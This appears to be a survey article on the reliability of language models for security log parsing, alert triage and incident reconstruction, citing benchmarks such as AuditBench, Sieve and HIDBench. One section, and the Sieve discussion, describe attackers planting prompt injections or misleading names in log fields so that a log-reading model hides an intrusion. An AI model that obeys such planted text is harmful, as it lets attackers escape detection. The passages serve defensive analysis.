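# Reliability of Language Models for Security Log Analysis and Incident Reconstruction

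## How logs are used to investigate an attack, and where language models come in

Security log analysis means reading *logs*, the records that computers write about their own activity, to find out whether somebody has attacked an organisation and what the attacker did. A log is a series of time-stamped entries, each about one event. Scarfone and Souppaya (2023), in *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, define an event as any observable occurrence in a computing asset, which includes both an employee's routine login and an attacker's. Operating systems, web servers, databases and security products all write logs, and nearly all of the entries describe ordinary work.

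Security teams use large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to interpret and produce text, because investigating attacks involves too much work for people to do alone. They use the models to read logs, sort alerts, reconstruct the course of an intrusion and suggest who was behind it. How reliable the answers are depends a good deal on the task, and also on how the logs reach the model and on the attacker, who writes some of the text the model reads.

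### An attack in four log lines

Here are four invented entries from one night. The machine `web01` is a company's public web server, and `files01` holds its documents.

```
02:11:52  web01    request  from=203.0.113.44  GET /old/settings.bak  status=200  agent="Mozilla/5.0"
02:19:30  files01  login    user=svc_backup  from=203.0.113.44  method=password  result=success
02:21:05  files01  process  user=svc_backup  command="tar -czf /tmp/q3.tgz /srv/finance"
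02:23:48  files01  network  to=198.51.100.9:443  bytes_sent=212000000
```

An investigator who suspects a break-in might join them like this:

| Time | What the log records | What the investigator infers |
|---|---|---|
| 02:11 | Someone at 203.0.113.44 requested an old settings file, and the server returned it | The file contained a password |
| 02:19 | The backup account logged in from the same address with the correct password | The visitor took the password from the file |
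| 02:21 | The account started a program that packs the finance folder into one compressed file | The program finished, and the visitor meant to steal the folder |
| 02:23 | The file server sent 212 megabytes to an outside address | Those megabytes were the packed folder |

The right-hand column describes a theft that took under twelve minutes, but nothing in that column appears in the logs. The last entry gives the number of bytes and their destination, but not what they contained. The same entries could have come from an administrator working from home who fetched an old settings file, logged in to the backup account and copied the finance folder to an off-site store. To tell whether this was a theft or routine work, the investigator would look for a password in the settings file, check whether the backup account had ever logged in from that address, and find out who runs 198.51.100.9. The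 first and last of these checks need information from outside the logs.

Even the order of events is partly an inference, because it depends on both machines' clocks being right. If the clock on `files01` ran ten minutes fast, the login actually happened at 02:09:30, before anyone had requested the settings file, which would rule out the stolen-password theory.

Real cases require the same kind of joining. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a malware exercise with 3,694 log events, in which only a shared internal address connected three sets of records. Intrusion detection alerts pointed to a machine at that address but did not identify the user. Authentication records tied a username to the address and contained nothing malicious. Web records showed a script download, which might have been harmless.

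### From alert to attribution

The team that does this work is the *security operations centre* (SOC), which MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes as the operational focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. Its central tool is the *SIEM* (security information and event management) system, which collects logs from many sources and lets analysts search and correlate them. Related systems, called SOAR, automate parts of the response. Some SIEM errors arise before any analysis starts. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from a group of government agencies, warns about unsynchronised time stamps, sources that use different names for the same field, and gaps in collection. If an organisation forwards logs from only ten of its twelve account servers, the SIEM will miss whatever happens on the other two.

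In *detection*, software raises an alert, for instance because a file server has sent 100 megabytes to an address it had never contacted before. In *alert triage*, somebody decides whether to investigate the alert or close it. If it needs *investigation*, analysts gather related records to find out what else the machine did, who was logged in and where they connected from. In *incident reconstruction*, they put the findings in order and work out what the attacker did and with what effect. They often label the attacker's steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' goals and techniques. *Attribution*, which means naming whoever was responsible, comes last and is not always attempted.

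The stages require different degrees of certainty. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US standards institute NIST, tells investigators to "determine" the sequence of events but only to "attempt to determine" which threat actors were involved. The four invented entries, for example, support a fairly good timeline but provide almost no evidence about the culprit, since anyone can rent a server with an address.

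The consequences of a mistake also depend on the stage at which it occurs. Wrongly closing an alert ends the investigation before anyone builds a timeline. A reconstruction that starts at the 02:19 login and misses the web request leads the team to reset one password but leave the settings file online. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search for other affected machines can let an incident continue on them indefinitely.

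A model may also read the investigators' own notes. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google keeps these notes. An alert or an employee's report opens a ticket, and analysts record evidence and hypotheses in it as they work. At the end, someone condenses the ticket into a summary for managers, auditors and lawyers. Because analysts write the notes during the investigation, a ticket can contain guesses that a later comment contradicts. A model that summarises it has to work out which statements still hold.

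### Text that the attacker wrote

In the 02:11 entry, the web server observed the time and the sender's address itself, but it copied the requested path and the agent string, by which a browser identifies itself, from the visitor's request. The visitor also wrote the command line at 02:21, including the file name `q3.tgz`. When a login fails, the log typically keeps whatever username the person typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a study of attacks on log-reading models, treats the agent string, the web address, the attempted username and the domain name in a lookup request as fields an attacker controls.

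Text that an attacker has put in a log entry is a manageable problem for software that matches fixed patterns. But a language model reads the whole entry as text, so an attacker can include an instruction to the model (*prompt injection*) or choose names that make an attack look like routine maintenance.

The names that appear in logs can affect whether a model judges activity to be an attack. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian et al., 2026) tested five models and examined the 19 false alarms shared by at least four of them. In 18, the models' written reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, scripts or scheduled tasks. One model called a task named `clear_logs` the most damning evidence, although the data's publishers had labelled that section benign. Nobody was trying to deceive the models in that test, but if an ominous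 name can make harmless activity look like an attack, it is reasonable to suspect that an ordinary name can make an attack look harmless.

An intruder with enough control over a machine can also delete or alter its logs. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* recommends copying entries promptly to a central store. This protects against later tampering, but not against entries that were misleading when the machine wrote them.

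### Three ways to give logs to a model

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit is called its *context window* and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Logs fill this window quickly. In the data of Anand and colleagues, 1,000 raw lines took up 100,000 to 128,000 tokens, which is all that many models can hold. One three-minute recording on Windows machines contained 1.78 million raw lines. Converting that recording to a compact form, with one line for each interaction between, for example, a program and a file, reduced it to 3,189 lines.

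The simplest approach, which Anand and colleagues used, is to cut the log into consecutive chunks, ask the model the same question about each, and pool the answers. The model reads every line but never sees two chunks together. On a busy network the four invented entries would probably land in four different chunks, and none of them is alarming alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash found two of five data thefts with 200-line chunks, five with 400-line chunks and three with 800-line chunks, but with only five cases these differences may be mostly noise. The researchers describe performance as fairly stable across chunk sizes, though the smallest chunks occasionally left out necessary context. Because of the cost, they did not test alert triage on attacks whose evidence spans very long periods, where chunking would probably do worst.

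*Retrieval* selects lines before the model reads anything. In the system that Cadet and colleagues built, prewritten queries search the SIEM for suspicious patterns and compress the matches into short summaries, such as which addresses set off which alerts and how often. For each question the system passes on the seven summaries closest to it in meaning. The team compared this with pasting in raw logs until the space ran out. On the 3,694-event exercise the raw method got only 22 to 158 entries in, or 0.6% to 4.3% of the total. These were the earliest entries, mostly routine start-up activity, and every model identified the victim's machine and missed all of the attacker's servers. (Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, all received the same 22 entries, so the cut-off probably owes something to the set-up, and the comparison flatters retrieval somewhat.)

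Selecting what the model receives can also leave out evidence. One of the queries returned only the ten most frequent items, so the model never received the eleventh address from which the attackers controlled infected machines. In another scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 found 50% of the reference answers when it received three summaries and 100% when it received seven. If nobody has written a query for a technique, there is no summary to retrieve, and a model that works from retrieved text cannot determine whether the technique was absent or nobody searched for it.

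The third approach makes the model an *agent*, which writes a database query, reads the result and uses it to choose the next query. Human analysts work similarly. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) observes that they start from one alert, take an address or account from it, look up everything connected to that, and repeat. The test gives an agent 57 tables of logs from a fictional company. An agent that began with the 212-megabyte transfer could look up what ran on `files01` just before, find the login, take the address 203.0.113.44 from it and search the web server's records for the same address.

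An agent could also stop at the login, note that the password was correct, and close the case. It sees only the data it queries, so one early mistake can keep it from finding the evidence that a better query would have led to. Wu and colleagues cap the number of steps an agent can take. They also cap the rows and characters a query can return, because a careless query would otherwise overfill the context window, but this may cut off the decisive row.

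### Counting the errors

To score a model, researchers need *ground truth*, the known correct answer. Each item (an alert, a chunk of log, a time window) is then a true positive if the model flags a real attack, a false positive if it flags something harmless, a false negative if it passes over a real attack, and a true negative if it passes over something harmless. With TP, FP, FN and TN for the four counts:

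$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{FP}{FP+TN}\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real attacks that the model finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that are genuine. The F1 score combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, and it is low whenever either is low.

Suppose a day's logs contain 10 windows with an attack and 10,000 harmless ones. A model flags 9 of the 10 attack windows and 5% of the harmless ones.

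| | Model flags it | Model passes over it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (10) | 9 | 1 |
| Harmless (10,000) | 500 | 9,500 |

With a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, the model gives analysts 509 alarms, of which 9 are real. Its precision is about 1.8% and its F1 is about 0.035. It classifies about 95% of all windows correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify about 99.9% correctly. Finding the tenth attack would raise precision only to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

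Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument long before language models. He imagined a small site that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an alarm $A$ signals a real intrusion $I$ is

$$P(I\mid A)=\frac{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A\mid I)+P(\neg I)\,P(A\mid \neg I)}$$

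with $P(I)=2\times10^{-5}$. Even a detector that catches everything must wrongly flag no more than about one record in 100,000 if two thirds of its alarms are to be genuine. At one in 1,000, about 2% are, and Axelsson expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off.

So precision measured on a test set does not carry over to a live network. On a test with 100 attack windows and 100 harmless ones, the same model as in the example would find 90 attacks and raise 5 false alarms, which is a precision of 95%.

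A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted. When Anand and colleagues tested for lateral movement (an intruder's spread from one machine to another), Gemini 2.5 Flash found all five attacks in the laboratory data and raised 11 false alarms in 19,950 log lines. That is a false positive rate of 0.06% per line, but only 5 of its 16 alarms were real, a precision of 31%. For alert triage, the same team counts an attack as found if the model flags any chunk of that recording, so a model that flags every chunk gets full recall, and only its false alarms reveal that it is flagging indiscriminately.

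Precision improves in triage because detectors have already filtered the stream, so real attacks make up a larger share of what is left. The main risk at this stage is that a model closes every alert about a real attack, so no analyst sees it even though the detectors flagged it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Tests on fixed sets of logs are repeatable and have known answers, so they are the best source for recall and false positive rates, but they are easy to get wrong. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine methodological pitfalls in every paper. The pitfalls that bear directly on logs include input that the software silently truncates, results that depend on the wording of the prompt, conclusions about one model drawn from tests of another, and leakage, where the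 test data was in the model's training data. When Evertz and colleagues added a fifth of a test set to a model's training data, F1 rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.11. Cadet and colleagues took their 17 malware scenarios from public exercises with published solutions, some of them from 2021, so the answers may well have been in the models' training data.

Tests of agents also measure whether a model looks in the right places, but their results mix that skill with the ability to write a correct query. Injection experiments place hostile text in logs and measure how often the model's verdict changes. A high success rate proves that the model is vulnerable, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that it is safe, because a real attacker can keep trying new wordings after the experimenters stop. Simulated pipelines follow an attack through every stage and can show how small errors add up, if the assumed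 mix of alerts resembles a real one.

Only trials with human analysts can show whether a team works better with a model than without it, or whether its members stop checking the model's output, but these trials are slow and small. The trial by Kramer and colleagues involved 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, and it used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model that was already dated when the study appeared. Surveys and operating figures from working teams cover far more cases, but however large the sample, they omit attacks that everybody missed. A documented real intrusion, such as one that AI systems both carried out and helped to investigate, can show that something is possible under working conditions, but not how often it happens.

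## Turning raw log lines into structured data

The four invented entries had labels such as `user=` and `from=`, so a search for everything 203.0.113.44 did would have been easy. Many real logs are less tidy. On a Linux server, the remote-login program SSH would record the 02:19 login as a sentence, much like this one, followed here by a colleague's routine login:

```
Accepted password for svc_backup from 203.0.113.44 port 50122
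Accepted password for amara from 10.0.4.17 port 41877
```

The same statement in the program's code produced both lines by filling the blanks in a fixed sentence. *Log parsing* means recovering that sentence, called the *template*, and the values that filled its blanks. The template here is `Accepted password for <*> from <*> port <*>`, and the first line's values are `svc_backup`, `203.0.113.44` and `50122`. A SIEM also needs a name for each blank so an analyst can search all source addresses at once.

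Writing and maintaining parsers by hand is slow. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026) estimate that maintaining Google's roughly 1,000 security parsers takes more than 4,000 engineer-hours a year. In *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs*, Piet, Fang and colleagues (2025) needed a 3,616-character search pattern just to extract the successful logins from an SSH log.

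### How a parser finds the template

Drain, a widely used conventional parser, doesn't use the meanings of words. It splits each line into words and follows a tree to a set of existing templates, branching first on the number of words and then on the opening words. It then compares the line with each of those templates, position by position. The two SSH lines each have eight words and agree in five positions, so their similarity is 0.625. This is above the threshold of 0.4 used in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026), so the lines match, and Drain puts wildcards in the three positions that differ. If a line matches no template, Drain starts a new one.

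This only works if the values vary. If `svc_backup` were the only account that logged in with a password, Drain would treat its name as part of the fixed text.

A language model can often tell from a single line that `svc_backup` is an account name. *System Log Parsing with Large Language Models* (Beck et al., 2025) reviews 29 parsers that use such models. A typical prompt contains an instruction, a few example lines with their templates, a rule for formatting the answer, and the line to parse. Many of the parsers first group similar lines, then give the model several lines from one group, chosen to differ as much as possible, so that it can identify which words change.

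Fourteen of the 29 parsers keep a *cache* of finished templates and reuse a template when a new line fits it, so they don't have to call the model for every line. This saves many calls on LogHub-2.0, a standard test set with more than 50 million lines but fewer than 3,500 templates. The designs came from early systems such as LLMParser, which trained small models on 50 labelled lines per dataset, and LogParser-LLM, which used a tree of shared line openings to reduce the number of calls.

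A cache also makes the output more consistent, since some models answer differently between runs even with randomness set to zero. But if the first template is wrong, the parser will apply it to every later line that matches, unless a revision step corrects it.

### Accuracy, speed and cost

Researchers score parsers in several ways. *Grouping accuracy* is the share of lines that the parser puts into exactly the right group. *Parsing accuracy* is the share of lines in which it correctly labels every word as fixed or variable. *Template F1* counts templates instead of lines, and a template is correct only if both its group and its text are correct.

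Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *CelerLog*, ran parsers on the 14 LogHub-2.0 datasets, using GPT-5.2 wherever a parser needed a model. These are averages per dataset:

| Parser | Grouping accuracy | Parsing accuracy | Template F1 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain (no model) | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 90 |
| LILAC | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 772 |
| LogBatcher | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 477 |
| LUNAR | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1,126 |
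| CelerLog (hybrid) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 110 |

CelerLog is the team's own system, so its lead deserves some caution. It parses 98.7% of lines by comparing them statistically and sends only the rest to a language model. It makes about 34 model calls per dataset, compared with more than 370 for LUNAR. When the team had GPT-5.2 parse the common lines too, parsing accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.62, which they attribute mainly to the model marking the wrong words as variables. Statistical comparison therefore seems to work better than a language model for repetitive lines. *DeepParse* (2026) also leaves routine parsing to ordinary software, which applies search patterns that a model wrote in advance for the variable parts. This is nearly 100 times faster than having a large model parse line by line.

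These averages mostly reflect performance on common lines. *TRAIL* (Hodaeian, Li and Chen, 2026) separately examines templates with fewer than five lines each. These make up 20% of the templates in LogHub-2.0 but account for only 1,446 of its 50.4 million lines. A parser that got all 1,446 wrong would lose about 0.003 percentage points of parsing accuracy over the pooled lines. One of these rare templates, which reports repeated authentication failures, occurs twice in 16.6 million lines.

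On the rare templates, Drain's parsing accuracy fell from 0.44 to 0.21 and LILAC's from 0.69 to 0.39. The model was Llama-3-8B, which is small and old, so a current one might lose less accuracy. Drain still grouped 98% of the rare lines correctly but often failed to identify which words were values. TRAIL, the study's remedy, uses a model to generate alternative values for a rare line, such as other addresses, so that the parser has variation to work with. This raised accuracy on rare templates to 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the best existing parser.

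Even the reference answers depend partly on convention, because researchers rarely have the source code that produced the logs. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Story About Cohesion and Separation*, scored the same parsers against four published sets of corrections. On the OpenStack dataset, LUNAR's parsing accuracy ranged from about 0.44 to 0.96 depending on the set, so a difference of a few points between two parsers means little.

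### How a parsing error reaches the investigation

Suppose a parser has learned the loose template `Accepted <*> for <*>`. The template matches the 02:19 login, but its second wildcard puts all of `svc_backup from 203.0.113.44 port 50122` in the username field. Piet and colleagues call this *overcapture*. An investigator who starts from the web request and searches the source-address field for 203.0.113.44 would not find the login, and nothing would indicate that a record was missing. A text search of the raw lines would still find it, which is a good reason to keep them.

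A parser can also make the opposite mistake and treat a value as fixed text. *LogICL* (2025) describes how this splits lines about one kind of event into several templates, causing a detector that looks for unfamiliar formats to raise alarms about ordinary activity.

Even correct parsing can lose evidence if the next program uses only the template. Some anomaly detectors receive each line as a template number and look for unusual sequences. These detectors treat the two SSH logins as the same event because they don't receive the username and address that distinguish them. Parsing accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a detector will work, as earlier research cited in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* found. The format can also matter when a language model reads the logs. Anand and colleagues found that a compact version of the logs improved some models' verdicts.

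Fields can also go missing at the naming stage. Piet and colleagues built Matryoshka, in which a model writes a parser once, with a precise pattern and a name for each field, and ordinary software then runs it. Searches that used Matryoshka's own field names had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.95. When the team translated the names into OCSF, a standard vocabulary that many SIEMs share, precision fell to 0.66 and recall to 0.69. Some fields had no good equivalent among OCSF's tens of thousands, and a search by standard name misses any field that was mistranslated. These figures come from Gemini 1.5 models. Newer models may translate better, but the vocabulary would still be ambiguous.

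### Do the standard datasets resemble attack evidence?

The 14 datasets are mostly unrelated to security and include logs from supercomputers, data-processing clusters and a phone health app. Piet and colleagues note that some are over 20 years old and that several are heavily anonymised, which removes the names and addresses an investigator would follow. The SSH dataset is more relevant to security, and the parsers rank differently on it. Shan and colleagues found that LILAC with GPT-5.2 parsed 37% of SSH lines correctly, compared with 59% for Drain.

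To test parsers on logs closer to those used in security work, Piet and colleagues collected five kinds of log from files that users had attached to Red Hat bug reports. They scored parsers by *group similarity*, which gives a line zero if the parser merges its group with another. LILAC averaged 0.90 on the standard datasets. On the new logs, it scored 1.00 for scheduled jobs and 0.92 for SSH, but 0.40 for DHCP (the service that assigns network addresses) and 0.13 for Linux audit records, which are often central to an investigation.

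The comparison is not quite fair to LILAC. On the standard datasets it received lines without the timestamp and machine name, while on the new ones it had to parse the whole line. The team also made the reference answers by correcting Matryoshka's output, which probably favours Matryoshka. Still, investigators also get whole lines, so the drop matters to them whatever its cause.

Neither collection provides much information about attacks. The labels in the bug-report logs mark formats and fields, not intrusions. A model that scores well on them keeps usernames and addresses intact during parsing, which an investigation needs, but the score does not show that the model would recognise a stolen password in use.

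### Having the model write the search

Sieve, the system that Luo and colleagues built, does without a permanent parser. An analyst asks a question in plain language, for example which users logged in from two different addresses within 60 seconds. Sieve then works as follows:

1. A conventional parser such as Drain goes through the log and keeps one example line for each template. This takes about a minute for 378,000 lines.
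2. Sieve gives a language model the question, the examples and 100 randomly chosen lines.
3. The model writes a short program, normally in Python.
4. Sieve checks the program for forbidden operations and runs it on the entire log, with no network access. If it fails, the model receives the error message and can try again up to four times.

The rows the program prints are the final result. The model uses the templates only to see which formats exist, so crude templates do little harm.

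The researchers tested Sieve on 133 questions about the five bug-report logs. With Gemini 3.1 Pro and Drain's templates, it averaged an F1 of 0.97 on simple searches and 0.91 on questions that required counting or connecting several lines. The median question took 63 seconds. For comparison, the researchers wrote scripts themselves, imitating an analyst with less than ten minutes to spare. On the complex questions, Sieve cut the error (1 minus F1) from the scripts' 0.34 to 0.10. On simple searches, the scripts did slightly better in four of the five logs.

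Sieve's worst errors are hard to notice. One question asked for DHCP exchanges that broke the rules of the protocol. The model's program left out some of the rules and found only 19% of the violations, but 99.8% of the rows it returned were right, so an analyst who spot-checked them would have found almost nothing wrong. With GPT-5.4 instead of Gemini, average F1 fell from 0.95 to 0.84, perhaps partly because the team had developed the prompt on Gemini. Seven of the 21 complex DHCP questions scored zero, and in each case the program ran without an error but returned the wrong rows.

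Other mistakes are easier to catch. *Effective and Efficient Threat Hunting with Small Language Models* (2025) had small models write queries in KQL, a Microsoft query language, and many of the queries named columns that did not exist. A database rejects such a query, so the analyst knows to try again.

Missing formats are a particular danger. When the model received only one sample line and no templates, its program for counting failed logins to the root account scored zero because it looked for `Failed password for root` and missed failed logins recorded with `user=root`. Templates fixed this, but one of the template-finders the team tested deliberately drops rare formats. In the DHCP log, it would discard any template with fewer than 38 lines. Overall accuracy barely suffered, probably because few of the test questions depended on rare lines, but the evidence of an intrusion might well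 be in one.

### Reading every line or writing a query

A model that reads every line can detect events that nobody thought to query for. But reading millions of lines a day this way is slow and expensive, the model's conclusions may change between runs, and any text an attacker gets into the log also enters the model's input.

A faulty query makes the same mistake on every line, which makes it easier to correct. A colleague can read the query, notice that it covers only one way of recording a failed login, add the other and run it again. The saved query will return the same rows each time, but asking the model again may produce different results. Luo and colleagues found a few questions whose F1 swung between 0 and 1 from one run to the next. An investigator should therefore keep the query with the case file, and for important questions it makes sense to generate several queries and compare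 their results.

Having the model write a query reduces the attacker's influence but doesn't eliminate it. Once the program is written, it treats an instruction hidden in a log line as text to search. But the model sees sample lines before it writes the program, and Sieve's Drain set-up includes the first line of every new format. An attacker who can produce a line with an unusual format, such as by typing a username with several spaces, has a good chance of getting it into the prompt. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a well-made injection could lead the model to write plausible code that returns the wrong rows. Sieve's restrictions would stop that code from sending data out, but the code could still omit the attacker's address from the answer.

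Sieve also searches only one log at a time, so connecting the 02:11 web request with the 02:19 login would take two separate questions.

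## Tests on fixed logs: does this record show an attack?

Once a model has the right log lines, it still has to determine whether they show an attack. Researchers test this by giving it logs recorded on a machine during an attack or ordinary work, then comparing its answer with what they know happened. The results depend heavily on the model, the log format and the wording of the question, but many models make the same mistake of classifying harmless activity as an attack.

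### AuditBench: 51 recordings and four questions

The most detailed of these tests is AuditBench, by Anand and colleagues. It contains 51 short recordings of what programs did on Linux and Windows machines, such as which files they opened and which addresses they contacted. The team made 25 in a laboratory and took 26 from OpTC, a public collection of logs from the US defence research agency DARPA. Fifteen recordings contain no attack, but five of those show activity that had set off a conventional detector, the kind of false alarm a SOC has to sort out every day.

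The model answers one of four questions about each recording:

- Is this an attack or a false alarm? (alert triage)
- What did the intruder set up in order to get back in later, and when? (persistence)
- Which connection could give the intruder control of another machine? (lateral movement)
- Which files left the machine, and when? (exfiltration)

For the last three, the model gets no credit for a vague suspicion. For a question about the theft from `files01`, it would have to give the path of the stolen files and the time of the transfer.

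Anand and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash from Google, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download. Each model rated its findings as low, medium or high suspicion, and only "high" counted as an alarm. These are the OpTC results:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
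| Triage: attacks found (of 5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Triage: harmless chunks flagged (of 145) | 12 | 12 | 116 | 115 | 24 |
| Lateral movement: found (of 19) | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Lateral movement: false alarms | 3 | 12 | 33 | 30 | 15 |
| Persistence: found (of 4) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Persistence: false alarms | 3 | 7 | 34 | 22 | 18 |
| Exfiltration: found (of 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Exfiltration: false alarms | 0 | 0 | 22 | 10 | 4 |

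All five models caught all five attacks in alert triage, but the two Gemini models also flagged about 80% of the harmless chunks. Each attack recording is three to seven chunks long, and flagging any one of them counts as finding the attack. A program that flagged 80% of chunks at random would have about a 99% chance of finding all five attacks, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect recall is almost no evidence that it recognised them. GPT-5 flagged 8% of the harmless chunks. Random flagging at that rate would find all five attacks about once in 200 tries, so GPT-5 probably did recognise them.

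Lateral movement was the hardest task. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, but about four in five of its alarms were wrong. Three of the five OpTC recordings for this task involve WMI, a Windows feature that lets one machine run commands on another. Administrators also use WMI, which may be part of why the task is hard.

Llama 4 Maverick found all five attacks in the laboratory recordings and flagged none of the 21 harmless chunks. But nobody was using the laboratory machines for anything else during the attacks, and on the busier OpTC network it raised 24 false alarms.

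### Why the larger models did not always win

Smaller models often matched or beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the largest available when Anand and colleagues ran the test. In the laboratory data, GPT-5 mini found four of the five persistence cases with one false alarm, while GPT-5 found two with no false alarms. GPT-5 came out ahead on exfiltration, finding all five cases with three false alarms.

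The researchers don't explain this pattern, but their data suggest that GPT-5 was sometimes more cautious about assigning "high" verdicts rather than less able to detect attacks. When they also counted "medium" verdicts as alarms, GPT-5 found 9 of the 24 lateral movements in the two collections instead of 2, but also raised about 16 more false alarms. With the same change, Llama 4 Maverick found no additional attacks in triage, and its false positive rate rose by 66 percentage points. A model's F1 ranking therefore depends partly on how readily it assigns a "high" verdict.

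The log format also changes the ranking. In the triage task, GPT-5 mini found all three Linux attacks when it read raw logs and none when it read the compact format, which has one line per interaction. On every task, Llama 4 Maverick did better with the compact format, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did at least as well with raw logs.

Changing the prompt can also help or hurt. Anand and colleagues wrote a second version that describes attackers' usual methods, lists things to ignore (such as temporary files) and tells the model to weigh the evidence before deciding. On compact logs, this raised GPT-5 mini's F1 for exfiltration from 0.12 to 0.62, mostly by cutting false alarms, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 for triage fell from 0.22 to 0.13. The team had revised the prompt after studying false alarms in two laboratory recordings per task, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new logs.

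With so few attacks, luck also affects the result. A model that catches 55% of attacks in the long run would still catch five out of five about one time in 20.

### What sets off the false alarms

The models often treated the order of events as suspicious, along with ominous names such as `clear_logs`. They cited event order in 17 of the 19 false alarms that at least four models shared, for example when Windows Explorer launched a script interpreter that then ran a script. In some cases they cited a burst of activity. Both attackers and scheduled maintenance scripts leave such patterns.

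Four of the 19 were hard to judge without knowing more about the organisation. In one, something had switched off system integrity checks. DARPA labelled all four benign and the team kept those labels, though a SOC might well want to know about a disabled integrity check.

Most of the false alarms, 350 of them, came from only one or two models. Anand and colleagues therefore suggest combining several models, but they did not test any voting rule, and their figures show that a strict one would help little. In alert triage, requiring four of the five models to agree would leave 14 false alarms, compared with 15 for GPT-5 alone. In lateral movement, the same rule would leave only one false alarm, but on OpTC it could find at most 2 of the 19 attacks, because GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick found just one each. Requiring two models to agree might be a better compromise.

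Over-suspicion is common but not universal. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) tested two open models on 75 recordings of activity on individual machines. Qwen 2.5 7B missed 16 of 51 anomalous recordings and flagged one of 24 normal ones, while a Llama model missed six and flagged two. (The rule-based system Wazuh missed 35.) Agents that triage alerts can also miss many attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found that every approach it compared dismissed at least 40% of attack alerts, and the model in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) discarded a third of the attacks that reached it. The task may explain part of the difference, since AuditBench prompts the model to look for an attacker, whereas a model that filters alerts is meant to close most of them.

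### How accurate the explanations were

AuditBench also tests whether a model that flags a real attack describes it correctly. Anand and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash score each explanation from 1 to 5 against a description of the actual attack. The averages were 3.79 for triage, 4.23 for exfiltration, 4.42 for persistence and 4.64 for lateral movement. To check the scoring, two researchers rated 30 explanations by hand. Gemini's scores were within one point of their consensus in 93% of cases and were slightly lower on average.

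The explanations of true attacks were mostly accurate, but the scores exclude attacks the model missed. A model that finds only the obvious attacks also has less to explain. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, scored a perfect 5.00 on exfiltration, although it had found only three of the seven thefts in the compact logs.

A model's explanation can cite real log lines correctly and still describe an attack that never happened, so an analyst can't tell from the explanation alone whether the attack is real. When the researchers checked the reasoning behind the 19 shared false alarms against the logs, they reported no invented entries. The scripts and tasks existed, but the models had misjudged what they meant.

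### HIDBench: finding the malicious events

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *HIDBench*, set a harder task. The model has to pick out the malicious events in a recording and describe the attack, in four steps:

1. Software cuts out the stretch of log that covers the attack, plus equally long stretches before and after it.
2. The model picks out the command lines that look most suspicious.
3. Software adds the files, programs and network addresses connected to those commands.
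4. The model uses this larger set to write an account of the attack and list the suspicious processes, files and addresses.

By default the model does this three times and a majority vote decides the result. Sun and colleagues tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and several with open weights, on nine recordings from three public sources. They report precision, the false positive rate and the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four counts:

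$$\text{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for a perfect result and about 0 for guessing. The study doesn't report recall, but for some recordings the published rates and event totals are enough to work out the counts:

| Recording | Malicious events | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NodLink HW17 (481 events) | 16 | 7 found, 3 false alarms | 13 found, 10 false alarms | 14 found, 21 false alarms |
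| DARPA-E3 THEIA (121,263 events) | 64 | 6 found, 1 false alarm | 5 found, 1 false alarm | 4 found, 4 false alarms |
| DARPA-E5 THEIA (112,741 events) | 56 | 4 found, 15 false alarms | 4 found, 47 false alarms | 4 found, 438 false alarms |

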